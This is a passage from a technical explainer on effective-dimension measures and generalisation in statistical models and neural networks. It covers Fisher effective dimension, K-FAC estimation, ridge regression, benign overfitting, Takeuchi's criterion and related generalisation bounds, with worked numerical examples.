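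We can count the boxes for the four-parameter model with $n=60{,}000$ by assuming that each parameter ranges over an interval of length 1 and that the eigenvectors line up with the parameters. The value of $1/\varepsilon$ is about 97.7. In a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the Fisher length is $\sqrt\lambda$ times the ordinary length, so we need $97.7\sqrt\lambda$ boxes, rounded up. This gives 186, 59, 19 and 7 boxes for the four directions. Covering the whole space takes $186\times59\times19\times7$, or about 1.46 million boxes, so the dimension is $\log(1.46\text{ million})/\log 97.7\approx 3.10$.

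To get a smooth formula, Berezniuk and colleagues replace rounding up with $\sqrt{1+x^2}$, which is close to 1 when $x$ is small and close to $x$ when $x$ is large. The number of boxes becomes

$$\prod_{i=1}^d\sqrt{1+\frac{n}{2\pi}\lambda_i}=\sqrt{\det\left(I+\frac{n}{2\pi}F\right)},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This changes the answer for the four-parameter model only slightly, from 3.10 to 3.07. The identity matrix also solves the problem with degenerate matrices, since a zero eigenvalue now contributes a factor of 1 rather than making the whole product zero.

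In most models, the Fisher matrix varies across the parameter space, so the definition averages the number of boxes over all settings:

$$\dim_n=\frac{2\log\mathbb{E}_\theta\sqrt{\det(I+\tfrac{n}{2\pi}\hat F(\theta))}}{\log(n/2\pi)},\qquad \hat F(\theta)=\frac{d}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}[\operatorname{tr}F(\theta')]}\,F(\theta).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the unweighted average over all settings in $\Theta$, and $\hat F$ is the Fisher matrix rescaled so that its eigenvalues average 1 over all directions and settings. The eigenvalues of the four-parameter model already average 1, so rescaling leaves them unchanged.

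Berezniuk and colleagues explain that only eigenvalues above $2\pi/n$ count. With 60,000 observations this threshold is about 0.0001, so all four eigenvalues are well above it. The effective dimension is still not 4. An eigenvalue above the threshold counts only partly if its direction spans few boxes. The weakest direction spans seven boxes and contributes $\log 7/\log 97.7\approx 0.42$.

### The global and local versions

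Abbas and colleagues made two small changes in 2020. They divided $n$ by its logarithm and multiplied it by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, both to help them prove a generalisation bound. (A later version uses two scales instead of one.) Their formula is

$$d_{n,\gamma}=\frac{2\log\mathbb{E}_\theta\sqrt{\det(I+\kappa\hat F(\theta))}}{\log\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\gamma n}{2\pi\log n}.$$

If the Fisher matrix is constant, with normalised eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_i$, this simplifies to

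$$d_{n,\gamma}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\log(1+\kappa\hat\lambda_i)}{\log\kappa}.$$

For the four-parameter model with $n=60{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$, $\kappa$ is about 868. The eigenvalues contribute 1.19, 0.85, 0.51 and 0.22, so the effective dimension is about 2.77, compared with 3.07 before the changes. Dividing by the number of parameters gives a normalised effective dimension of 0.69.

A single direction can contribute more than 1 here, which is impossible in MacKay's measure. The two measures are still closely related, because differentiating $\sum\log(1+\kappa\hat\lambda_i)$ with respect to $\log\kappa$ gives MacKay's measure of the normalised matrix at $z=1/\kappa$. For large $n$, the Fisher effective dimension is therefore roughly an average of MacKay's measure over many thresholds, from 1 down to $1/\kappa$. MacKay's measure of the four-parameter model is 3.74 at the lowest threshold,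 but the average also includes much higher thresholds, where the measure is smaller.

The global effective dimension averages over the whole parameter space, including settings that training would never reach. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (Abbas, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced a local version, which uses the same formula but replaces $\Theta$ with a ball of radius $\varepsilon>1/\sqrt n$ around the trained parameters $\theta^\star$, for both the average and the normalisation. Unlike the global version, it can differ between two networks with the same architecture but different training labels. Researchers can also track it during training (Pastori, Eyring and Schwabe, 2025, *Fisher Information, Training and Bias in Fourier Regression Models*).

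### What happens when the matrix is rescaled

The table compares the four measures on the four-parameter model. It also shows what happens to them when we multiply the raw Fisher matrix by 100 or add a fifth parameter that doesn't affect the predictions.

| Measure | Original model | Matrix multiplied by 100 | Useless parameter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trace divided by largest eigenvalue | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
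| MacKay's measure, $z=0.1$ | 2.06 | 3.77 | 2.06 |
| Fisher effective dimension, $n=60{,}000$, $\gamma=1$ | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.90 |

MacKay's measure rises to 3.77 because most of the eigenvalues are now far above 0.1. This rise is an artefact if the matrix changed only because we measured each parameter in units ten times as large. That change of units multiplies every entry of the Fisher matrix by 100 but leaves the model the same. We can avoid the artefact by converting the prior, and so $z$, to the new units.

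However, the Fisher matrix of a regression model also grows by a factor of 100 if the noise variance falls by the same factor. Each observation then determines the parameters more precisely, and MacKay's measure correctly increases. The Fisher effective dimension does not change, because dividing by the trace removes the overall size of the eigenvalues. This division also does not correct for rescaling the weights of some layers but not others, which changes the eigenvalues relative to one another.

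The last column shows the effect of adding a useless parameter. The parameter adds a zero eigenvalue, so the normalisation scales up the other four to keep the average at 1. The effective dimension rises to 2.90, although the model can make exactly the same predictions as before. If we divide by the number of parameters, the normalised effective dimension instead falls from 0.69 to 0.58. A comparison of networks of different sizes can therefore depend on which version the researchers report.

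### How the Fisher effective dimension depends on the amount of data

The boxes get smaller with more data, so more directions should count towards the effective dimension. For the four-parameter model with $\gamma=1$, the effective dimension rises from 2.34 with 1,000 examples to 2.77 with 60,000 and 3.08 with a million.

As $n$ grows without limit, the effective dimension approaches the rank of the Fisher matrix. We can see this from the simplified formula. If $\kappa\hat\lambda$ is large, $\log(1+\kappa\hat\lambda)$ is about $\log\kappa+\log\hat\lambda$. Dividing by $\log\kappa$ gives

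$$d_{n,\gamma}\approx r+\frac{\sum\log\hat\lambda_i}{\log\kappa},$$

where $r$ is the rank and the sum includes only the nonzero eigenvalues. For the four-parameter model the sum is about $-8.6$, so the effective dimension falls short of 4 by about $8.6/\log\kappa$. Since $\log\kappa$ grows very slowly, the shortfall does not disappear with any realistic amount of data. Even with a trillion examples, the effective dimension is only 3.62.

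Berezniuk and colleagues saw the same thing in simulations of simple neural networks. The effective dimension was considerably smaller than $d$ even for large $n$, and in a network with 55 parameters the two became close only when $n$ was very large. The researchers attribute this slow convergence to how unequal the eigenvalues are. Convergence is fast when all the eigenvalues are equal.

Abbas and colleagues proved that when the Fisher matrix varies across the parameter space, the global effective dimension approaches the matrix's highest rank anywhere in that space as $n$ grows. This happens because the definition averages the number of boxes before taking the logarithm. The number of boxes needed for a region of rank $r$ is proportional to $\kappa^{r/2}$, so the regions with the highest rank dominate the average when $n$ is large. If the matrix has rank 4 in 1% of the parameter space and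 rank 3 elsewhere, the limit is 4.

The effective dimension doesn't always increase with $n$. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a thin strip coiled into a spiral. From a distance it looks like a two-dimensional disc. Closer up it looks like a one-dimensional curve, and closer still its width becomes visible and it looks two-dimensional again.

Small samples can also distort the measure for an algebraic reason. With 100 examples, the four-parameter model has an effective dimension of 2.85, higher than with 60,000. If all four eigenvalues were 1, the effective dimension would be 4.82, more than the number of parameters. At this sample size $\kappa$ is only 3.5, so the 1 in $\log(1+\kappa\hat\lambda)$ has a large effect and the denominator $\log\kappa$ is small. With 18 examples, $\kappa$ is below 1 and the formula no longer gives a meaningful result. Abbas and colleagues warn that the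 geometric interpretation holds only when $n$ is large enough, and they check their conclusions over a wide range of values.

Lowering $\gamma$ reduces $\kappa$, just as having less data does. With 60,000 examples, the four-parameter model has an effective dimension of 3.24 instead of 2.77 when $\gamma=0.003$, a value that Abbas and colleagues used in 2021 to evaluate their bound. Comparisons between models are only meaningful if they use the same $n$ and $\gamma$.

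### Calculating effective dimension for large networks

These measures are impractical to calculate directly for a large network. The Fisher matrix of VGG11, with its 28 million parameters, has nearly 800 trillion entries. At four bytes each, they would take up about 3,000 terabytes.

The trace is the easiest part to compute because it equals the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability, which can be found without building the matrix. According to *Fisher Width*, this takes a number of operations proportional to $nd$, whereas building the full matrix and finding all its eigenvalues takes on the order of $nd^2+d^3$.

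Researchers can estimate the largest eigenvalues with the Lanczos method. It starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This produces a much smaller matrix, whose largest and smallest eigenvalues approximate those of the original. The method only needs products of the matrix with a vector, and for a Hessian, software can calculate each product with about as much computation as a few gradients.

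Maddox and colleagues used the Lanczos method to calculate 100 eigenvalues of ResNet18's Hessian, and estimated MacKay's measure from these alone. They argue that most of the other eigenvalues are close to zero and contribute little. Each one does contribute little, but together they can matter. Ten million eigenvalues, each a millionth of $z$, would add about 10 to the sum. The estimate also can't exceed 100, however many directions the data determine. It may still rank networks correctly, but it is best to treat it as a measure of the largest eigenvalues.

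A few leading eigenvalues aren't enough to calculate the Fisher effective dimension, because the logarithm gives more weight to small ones. In the four-parameter model, the smallest eigenvalue is 900 times smaller than the largest but still contributes 0.22. In 2021, Abbas and colleagues therefore estimated the whole spectrum using K-FAC, an approximation by Martens and Grosse.

K-FAC ignores the entries of the Fisher matrix that link different layers, which leaves one block per layer. It then approximates each block as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of the eigenvalues of its two factors. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. With K-FAC, we only need the eigenvalues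 of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, and multiplying them in pairs gives the million eigenvalues of the approximated block.

The approximation can be poor. Ignoring the links between layers never lowers the effective dimension and usually raises it, by a standard inequality for determinants. For a network with about ten million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, Abbas and colleagues report a local effective dimension of about 2.19 million, using $n=60{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$. The exact Fisher matrix, averaged over the available images, would give a much lower figure. Each image adds at most nine to the rank of a ten-class classifier's Fisher matrix, so the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 give a rank of at most 540,000. Even if all the nonzero eigenvalues were equal, the effective dimension would be only about 770,000. An average over all possible images could have a higher rank, but most of the reported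 figure must come from K-FAC's assumptions rather than from the images.

Abbas and colleagues also assume that the empirical Fisher is a good substitute for the Fisher matrix, though they acknowledge that this isn't always true. To address the resulting error, they prove that a small change in the Fisher matrix causes only a small change in the effective dimension. But their bound on that change divides by the average of $\sqrt{\det\hat F}$, which is zero if the matrix is degenerate everywhere, and they note that the result is informative only when this average is positive. The result is therefore of little help for large networks, whose Fisher matrices usually have many eigenvalues at or near zero.

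The remaining difficulty is the average over parameter settings, which researchers estimate by sampling settings at random (the Monte Carlo method). Qiskit, an open-source toolkit for quantum computing, includes a version of this calculation. The code runs the network and finds its gradients for each pair of sampled inputs and weights, then calculates the Fisher matrices, normalises them by the trace, and applies the formula of Abbas and colleagues.

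In 2020, Abbas and colleagues sampled 100 parameter settings, drawing each parameter uniformly between $-1$ and 1 and the inputs from a Gaussian distribution. They checked that 100 samples were enough for their models, which had at most 100 parameters, and noted that larger models would need more. A few settings with very large determinants can dominate the average, and a small sample may miss them.

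The determinants are too large for a computer to store. For the CIFAR-10 network above, half the log-determinant averaged about 7.4 million, so the number of boxes would be around $e^{7{,}400{,}000}$. We therefore work with logarithms. We subtract the largest value of half the log-determinant from each value, average the exponentials of the differences, take the logarithm of that average, and add the largest value back.

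For the local version, researchers usually skip the average and use only the trained parameters. Qiskit's *LocalEffectiveDimension* accepts only one set of weights. Abbas and colleagues tested this shortcut on their CIFAR-10 network and got a normalised effective dimension of 0.218156 from the trained parameters and 0.218158 from 1,000 random points in the surrounding ball. Close agreement is expected because the ball had a radius of $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.004. With ten million parameters, a step of that length changes a typical weight by about $10^{-6}$. In practice, the local effective dimension therefore describes the Fisher matrix at a single point.

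### Is a high effective dimension good or bad?

Abbas and colleagues interpret the measure in opposite ways in their two papers. In 2020, they counted a high global effective dimension as an advantage of their quantum neural network, because they took it as a sign that the network could fit a wide variety of functions. In 2021, they treated a low local effective dimension as a sign that a trained network would generalise well.

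Because of the normalisation, both readings concern how equal the eigenvalues are. For a given $d$, $n$ and $\gamma$, a constant Fisher matrix has the highest effective dimension when all its eigenvalues are equal and a lower one when a few dominate. The 2020 paper favours an even spectrum across random parameter settings, while the 2021 paper favours an uneven one at the trained setting.

These preferences are compatible because they apply to different stages. A model might be sensitive to most of its parameters at random settings, but training on data with a simple pattern might bring it to a setting where only a few directions matter. Such a model would be flexible enough to fit many datasets without using all of that flexibility on the simple one, like Wilson's polynomial of degree 150.

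A high global effective dimension is not evidence of good generalisation, because the 2020 paper's bound on the generalisation gap gets weaker as the global effective dimension rises. Whether the extra power is worth the weaker bound may depend on the task. Pastori and colleagues study effective dimension together with a model's bias towards the function it has to learn, since a model already biased towards that function needs less flexibility.

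The interpretations are harder to reconcile on trainability. *Quantum neural networks force fields generation* (2022), which applies quantum networks to the forces in molecules, associates a high effective dimension with better trainability because it can give gradient methods a more favourable landscape. *Neural Quantum Embedding* (2023), which proposes a way to improve how quantum models encode data, draws the opposite conclusion. Its method lowered the local effective dimension in all 200 cases tested, and the paper takes this as a sign of better generalisation and trainability, on the grounds that a smaller value means a smaller space of solutions. The measurements don't contradict each other, because the first paper uses the global effective dimension and the second uses the local one. But a larger space of functions and a smaller one can't both be the general reason that models train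 well.

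## Statistical models where effective dimension gives the generalisation gap

In linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, MacKay's measure gives the expected generalisation gap exactly. This result might fail for a neural network that violates any of the assumptions used to derive it.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the sum of squared errors plus $z$ times the sum of the squared parameters. If each row of the matrix $X$ holds one training input, the predictions for those inputs are

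$$\hat y=Sy,\qquad S=X(X^\top X+zI)^{-1}X^\top .$$

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and $S_{ij}$ is the weight of label $j$ in the prediction for input $i$. The weights depend on the inputs and on $z$, but not on the labels.

Suppose that each label is a true value plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. To find the gap, we keep the same inputs and draw a new label $y_i'$ for each. The old and new labels have the same distribution, but only the old ones affected the fit. Expanding the squares gives

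$$\mathbb{E}(y_i'-\hat y_i)^2-\mathbb{E}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2=2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)=2\sigma^2S_{ii}.$$

The training error is too optimistic because each prediction moves towards the noise in its own label, and $S_{ii}$ measures how far it moves. Averaging over the $n$ inputs gives

$$\text{expected gap}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}(S)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z},$$

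where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$. Statisticians call $\operatorname{tr}(S)$ the effective degrees of freedom. Since $X^\top X$ is the Hessian of half the summed squared error, the sum on the right is MacKay's measure. If we use the negative log-probability as the loss, which divides squared errors by $2\sigma^2$, the gap becomes $\operatorname{tr}(S)/n$. This is Akaike's formula with the effective degrees of freedom in place of the number of parameters.

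For the line with inputs 9, 10 and 11, a noise variance of 1 and $z=1$, the effective degrees of freedom are 1.02, so the expected gap is $2\times1.02/3\approx0.68$. Without the penalty, the effective degrees of freedom are 2 and the expected gap is 1.33.

### A smaller gap with a larger test error

The penalty halves the gap in this example, but whether it improves the predictions depends on the true line. The table gives the expected squared errors, with test errors measured on new labels at the same three inputs.

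| True line | Penalty | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either line below | None | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| $y=0$ | $z=1$ | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| $y=x-10$ | $z=1$ | 1.29 | 1.97 | 0.68 |

The penalty reduces the test error if the true line is flat, but if the true line slopes, the penalty flattens the fitted line too much and the test error rises. This systematic error, called bias, raises the training and test errors equally, so it cancels out of the gap. The effective degrees of freedom are 1.02 for both true lines, so we can't use them to tell which case we are in.

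### From linear models to networks

A neural network's predictions are not a linear function of the training labels, so it has no fixed matrix $S$. John Moody extended the argument to nonlinear networks in 1992. The key step is to replace $S_{ii}$ with the rate at which a prediction changes when its own label changes slightly. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the network's output for input $i$, and let $H$ be the Hessian of half the summed squared error. After a small change in label $i$, the minimum moves in the direction $(H+zI)^{-1}g_i$, so the effective number of parameters is

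$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i^\top(H+zI)^{-1}g_i .$$

If the network fits the data almost perfectly, $H$ is close to the sum of the matrices $g_ig_i^\top$, and we get MacKay's measure again. Moody proposed using the effective number of parameters to choose between nonlinear regression models, according to *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025).

The result is now an approximation, which works if label noise shifts the trained weights only slightly. If different noise would have led training to a different minimum, derivatives at the minimum it reached don't capture the noise's effect.

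The argument still assumes that new data have the same inputs as the training data. That can be reasonable in a designed experiment, such as an agricultural trial, but an image classifier has to label images it has never seen. The difference matters most for models that fit their training labels perfectly, because on the training inputs they always predict the old labels. Their expected squared error on new labels is therefore $2\sigma^2$, half from noise in the old labels and half from noise in the new ones. Curth and colleagues point out that this holds for every model that fits perfectly, so double descent, in which test error falls a second time, can appear only when models are tested on new inputs.

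### When fitting the noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, showed when a linear model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well on new inputs. Their model has more parameters than examples, and they choose the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Whether this fit predicts well depends mainly on the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is the Fisher matrix multiplied by the noise variance.

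They define two effective ranks for the eigenvalues that remain after the first $k$:

$$r_k=\frac{\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}.$$

If the remaining eigenvalues are all the same, both ranks equal the number of them. Otherwise $R_k$ is larger. With $k=0$, the first rank is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue.

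Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. If $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, fitting the noise increases the expected squared error by roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

up to a constant factor. The first term is the usual cost of estimating $k^*$ parameters. The second is the cost of the noise that the fit puts into the remaining, weaker directions. This cost is low if there are many more than $n$ of them, because a new input has only a small component along each one and the resulting errors mostly cancel. The model also has to learn the true pattern, and their bound guarantees this when $r_0$ is small compared with $n$.

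For example, take 100 training examples, five eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.0001. Then $r_0=6$, $k^*=5$ and $R_5=10{,}000$, so the noise adds about $0.05+0.01=0.06$ times its variance to the test error. The weak directions act much like a ridge penalty of $z=1$ on the five strong ones.

With only 150 weak directions and the same total variance, the noise adds more than $\sigma^2$ to the expected error, although $r_0$ is still 6. A low effective dimension is therefore not enough for good predictions in these models. A high one can also lead to poor predictions. If all 10,005 eigenvalues were 1, the noise would add almost nothing to the expected error, but the fit would recover only about 1% of the true pattern.

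Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of problems benign if these error terms vanish as $n$ grows. With infinitely many dimensions and a fixed covariance matrix, the eigenvalues must decay at a very particular rate. Eigenvalues proportional to $1/k^2$, for instance, fall too fast, and those proportional to $1/k$ fall too slowly to have a finite sum. Benign overfitting is much easier to get when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than $n$. Adding a small, equal amount of variance in every direction can then be enough, even if the main eigenvalues fall exponentially.

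These results are for the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that with other norms, such as the sum of absolute values, Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can give very different results, so the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix don't fully determine the outcome.

### Counting parameters at new inputs

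Curth and colleagues developed a measure of effective parameters that we can calculate at any set of inputs. It applies to smoothers, which are models whose prediction at an input $x$ is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i s_i(x)y_i$. If the weights don't depend on the labels, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives the prediction a variance of $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i(x)^2$. For $m$ chosen inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the effective number of parameters is

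$$p=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x_j)^2 .$$

For ordinary linear regression with fewer parameters than examples, $p$ at the training inputs equals the usual parameter count. For a model that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest training examples, it is $n/k$. With 10,000 examples, averaging five neighbours uses 2,000 effective parameters, and copying the nearest label uses 10,000.

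They applied the measure to three kinds of model in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent, using 10,000 MNIST images. In each case, the number of parameters had grown in two different ways:

- **Decision trees:** Belkin's team first grew a single tree with more and more leaves, then averaged more and more full-sized trees.
- **Boosting**, which adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors: they first added more rounds, then averaged several boosted models.
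- **Random-feature regression:** up to 10,000 features, each new feature gave the model another parameter to fit. Beyond that, the minimum-norm solution was equivalent to fitting 10,000 parameters to combinations of the features, and extra features only improved those combinations.

Test error peaked at the switch from the first way of adding parameters to the second. Curth and colleagues moved the peak by switching earlier, and they produced a second descent even in models that never fitted the training data perfectly. The effective number of parameters at the test inputs rose during the first stage and fell during the second. When they plotted test error against this number instead of the raw parameter count, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

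At the training inputs, the same measure equals the number of training examples, $n$, if the model can fit any labels perfectly and the weights don't depend on the labels. The prediction at each training input must then give a weight of 1 to that input's own label and 0 to all the others. The sum of squared weights is 1 at every training input, so $p=n$ however many parameters the model has. In the example with 10,005 parameters and 100 examples, the measure is 100 at the training inputs and only about 6 at new ones.

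MacKay's measure has the same limitation in linear regression. As $z$ approaches zero, the measure approaches the rank of the training Hessian, which stays at $n$ once there are more than $n$ independent features. A measure calculated on training data can therefore miss differences in generalisation among models that fit that data perfectly. Such measures may still work for neural networks, whose predictions depend on the labels in a more complicated way and whose training usually stops short of an exact fit. Curth and colleagues did not test neural networks and leave open whether a similar account would work for them.

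Their own measure needs test inputs but no test labels, so it could help with choosing a model. In a small experiment with boosted trees that fitted the training data almost perfectly, those with fewer effective parameters at the test inputs tended to have lower test error. The near-perfect fit matters because the measure reflects sensitivity to noise and ignores bias.

### The Takeuchi criterion

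Akaike's formula assumes that the model can represent the true distribution. In 1976, Kei Takeuchi derived a version without this assumption:

$$\text{expected gap}\approx\frac1n\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}C).$$

Here the loss is the negative log-probability of the label, $H$ is the Hessian of the expected loss, and $C$ is the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself, using real labels. $C$ has the same formula as the empirical Fisher, but averages over the true distribution.

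One direction with curvature $h$ and gradient variance $c$ shows where the formula comes from. A random sample of $n$ examples shifts the minimum by an amount with variance $c/(nh^2)$. The shift raises the expected loss by about $c/(2nh)$ and lowers the training loss by the same amount, so the direction adds $c/(nh)$ to the gap.

If the model matches the true distribution, $H=C$ and the trace is the number of parameters. But if we fit a line assuming the noise variance is 1 when it is really 4, then $C=4H$ and the gap is $8/n$ instead of Akaike's $2/n$. The Hessian is the same for either noise level, so we can't detect this difference from the Hessian alone.

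Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, tested the criterion on networks small enough to calculate the matrices exactly. They shrank images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to 7 by 7 greyscale pixels and trained five architectures, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks, with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of data. A typical network had about 4,200 parameters. Most eigenvalues of $H$ were close to zero, which makes its inverse unstable, so they discarded those below a thousandth of the largest. A lower cut-off sometimes made the estimates very noisy, and a higher one made them far too small.

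The criterion was an excellent estimate of the gap across these networks, while the trace of the Hessian followed the gap much less closely. In a separate experiment on 2,000 SVHN images, the criterion also followed the gap better than the parameter count did, both as the hidden layer grew and as more labels were randomised. However, Thomas and colleagues calculated $H$ and $C$ from the test data and its labels. Anyone with those can measure the gap directly, so the experiment supports the formula as an explanation of the gap more than as a way to predict it.

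Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 5,000 networks, the largest with about 134 million parameters. The criterion correlated well with the generalisation gap for networks close to the neural tangent kernel regime, where a very wide network changes so little during training that it behaves almost like a linear model. Outside this regime the correlation disappeared, and for one small three-layer network it was negative, although the researchers had calculated the criterion's matrices exactly. They judged closeness to the regime mainly by the ratio of parameters to examples, which they acknowledge is a rough guide. They also used crude approximations for the large networks and left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, both common in practice.

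### A soft rank for calibrated networks

Shoham and colleagues connect the Takeuchi criterion to MacKay's measure, which they call the soft rank. They set $z$ to the weight decay coefficient, the strength of the penalty on squared weights during training.

Their main result concerns the parameter setting that minimises the expected loss plus the penalty. It assumes plenty of data, a standard loss such as squared error or cross-entropy, and a network that is calibrated at that setting, with errors and confidence that are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Under these conditions, the Hessian, the Fisher matrix $F$ and the gradient matrix $C$ are equal before we add the penalty. The penalty adds $zI$ to the Hessian, so Takeuchi's trace becomes $\operatorname{tr}(F(F+zI)^{-1})$, which is MacKay's measure applied to the Fisher matrix.

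The paper's introduction describes the soft rank as exactly $n$ times the expected gap. The formal results are slightly weaker. The soft rank is an upper bound on this value, because the penalty also reduces the gradient matrix a little. The difference shrinks as the weight decay decreases, as long as the best weights stay bounded.

Many networks are overconfident, which breaks the calibration assumption. For these, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by $\operatorname{tr}(C)/\operatorname{tr}(F)$, which is roughly the network's squared error divided by the squared error expected from its confidence. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives its answer a probability of 99%. If it is wrong on 10% of new images, the ratio is about 10, so the gap is about ten times what the soft rank alone would predict. If it gets every training image right, the ratio on the training data is only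 about 0.01. For an overfitted network, this factor therefore can't be estimated from training data, although the soft rank can.

Shoham and colleagues tested the soft rank, computed from training data alone, on small networks similar to those of Thomas and colleagues. They used Kendall's correlation to measure how well it ranked the networks by generalisation gap, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. The soft rank of the Fisher matrix scored 0.84, so it put about 92% of pairs in the right order. With the K-FAC approximation, it scored 0.78. A log-determinant similar to the one in the Fisher effective dimension, but without the trace normalisation, scored 0.82. The trace scored only 0.28 and the largest eigenvalue 0.08. The soft rank became less reliable as networks overfitted more, as the theory predicts.

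The comparison favours the soft rank and the log-determinant because their formulas include the weight decay coefficient, which differed between networks by a factor of up to ten million. The trace and the largest eigenvalue do not include it. Stronger weight decay tends to reduce the generalisation gap, and it also reduces the soft rank of any given Fisher matrix. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the coefficient rather than the eigenvalues, and the published table does not include a correlation for weight decay alone.

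## Generalisation bounds for neural networks based on effective dimension

The formulas for linear models give the expected generalisation gap, but they are only approximate for neural networks. A generalisation bound instead guarantees, with high probability, that the gap is below a certain value. Abbas and colleagues proved one bound using the global effective dimension in 2020 and another using the local version in 2021.

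If the loss is always between 0 and 1, a ceiling above 1 rules nothing out, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

### The global bound

The 2020 theorem of Abbas and colleagues covers every setting of $d$ parameters between $-1$ and 1. It assumes that the loss stays within an interval of length $B$, and that moving every parameter by at most $t$ changes the loss by at most $Mt$. With $\kappa=\gamma n/(2\pi\log n)$, as in the definition of effective dimension, it states that

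$$\mathbb{P}\left(\text{some setting has a gap of at least }\frac{4M}{\sqrt\kappa}\right)\le c\,\kappa^{d_{n,\gamma}/2}\exp\left(-\frac{16\pi M^2\log n}{B^2\gamma}\right).$$

The constant $c$ depends on $d$ and on how much the Fisher matrix varies. (The full theorem also allows less smooth losses.)

The proof starts by covering the parameter space with boxes small enough that the generalisation gap hardly changes within each one. The effective dimension is defined by counting boxes, so it limits the number needed to about $c\,\kappa^{d_{n,\gamma}/2}$.

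The network at the centre of a box has weights that are fixed before the data are drawn, so its training loss is an average of $n$ independent values. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average differs from the expected loss by $\xi/2$ or more is at most $2\exp(-n\xi^2/2B^2)$. If the gap between training and expected loss changes by at most $\xi/2$ within the box, the same bound applies to the probability that at least one network in the box has a gap of $\xi$ or more.

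Finally, the proof adds up these probabilities over all the boxes. With $N$ boxes, every network has a gap below

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The four-parameter model from earlier needed 1.46 million boxes for $n=60{,}000$. If $B=1$ and the boxes are small enough for the loss, its ceiling is about 0.024 with 95% confidence. The CIFAR-10 network with ten million parameters had about $e^{7{,}400{,}000}$ boxes around its trained weights alone, which gives a ceiling of about 16.

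Since $\log N$ is about $\tfrac12 d_{n,\gamma}\log\kappa$, the ceiling is roughly $B\sqrt{d_{n,\gamma}\log\kappa/n}$. This has the same form as the VC bound, with effective dimension in place of the VC dimension. The ceiling is below $B$ only if the effective dimension is less than $n/\log\kappa$. For 60,000 examples and $\gamma=1$, $n/\log\kappa$ is about 8,900, while the reported effective dimension of the CIFAR-10 network is 2.19 million.

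### How much data the global bound needs

In the theorem, the factor $\kappa^{d_{n,\gamma}/2}$ grows with the amount of data, while the exponential factor shrinks. The theorem assumes that the Fisher matrix has full rank, so the effective dimension approaches $d$ as $n$ grows. Abbas and colleagues note that the right-hand side then goes to zero only if $\gamma$ is below about $32\pi M^2/(dB^2)$. So $\gamma$, which they introduced to help prove the bound, has to shrink in proportion to $1/d$.

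If we put this value of $\gamma$ into the ceiling $4M/\sqrt\kappa$, it becomes

$$B\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}.$$

The effective dimension has dropped out, and we are back to counting parameters.

For a network with 100,000 parameters and $M=B=1$, $\gamma$ has to be about 0.001. The ceiling then falls below 1 only with about 1.4 million examples, and reaches 0.1 with about 190 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which makes $\kappa$ 0.87, too small for a meaningful effective dimension.

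The bound is more practical for small models. The 2020 paper compares quantum and classical networks with at most 100 parameters. For 100 parameters, the corresponding numbers are about 650 and 117,000 examples.

At realistic sample sizes $n$, the effective dimension can be well below the parameter count $d$, which allows a larger $\gamma$ and a tighter generalisation bound. This improvement disappears as $n$ grows.

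### Networks with a degenerate Fisher matrix

Both theorems assume that the logarithm of the Fisher matrix changes at a limited rate as the parameters change. The logarithm of a zero eigenvalue is minus infinity, so the matrix must have full rank everywhere. In *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models*, Datres, Leonardi and colleagues (2024) object that this requirement excludes over-parameterised models, whose Fisher matrices usually lack full rank.

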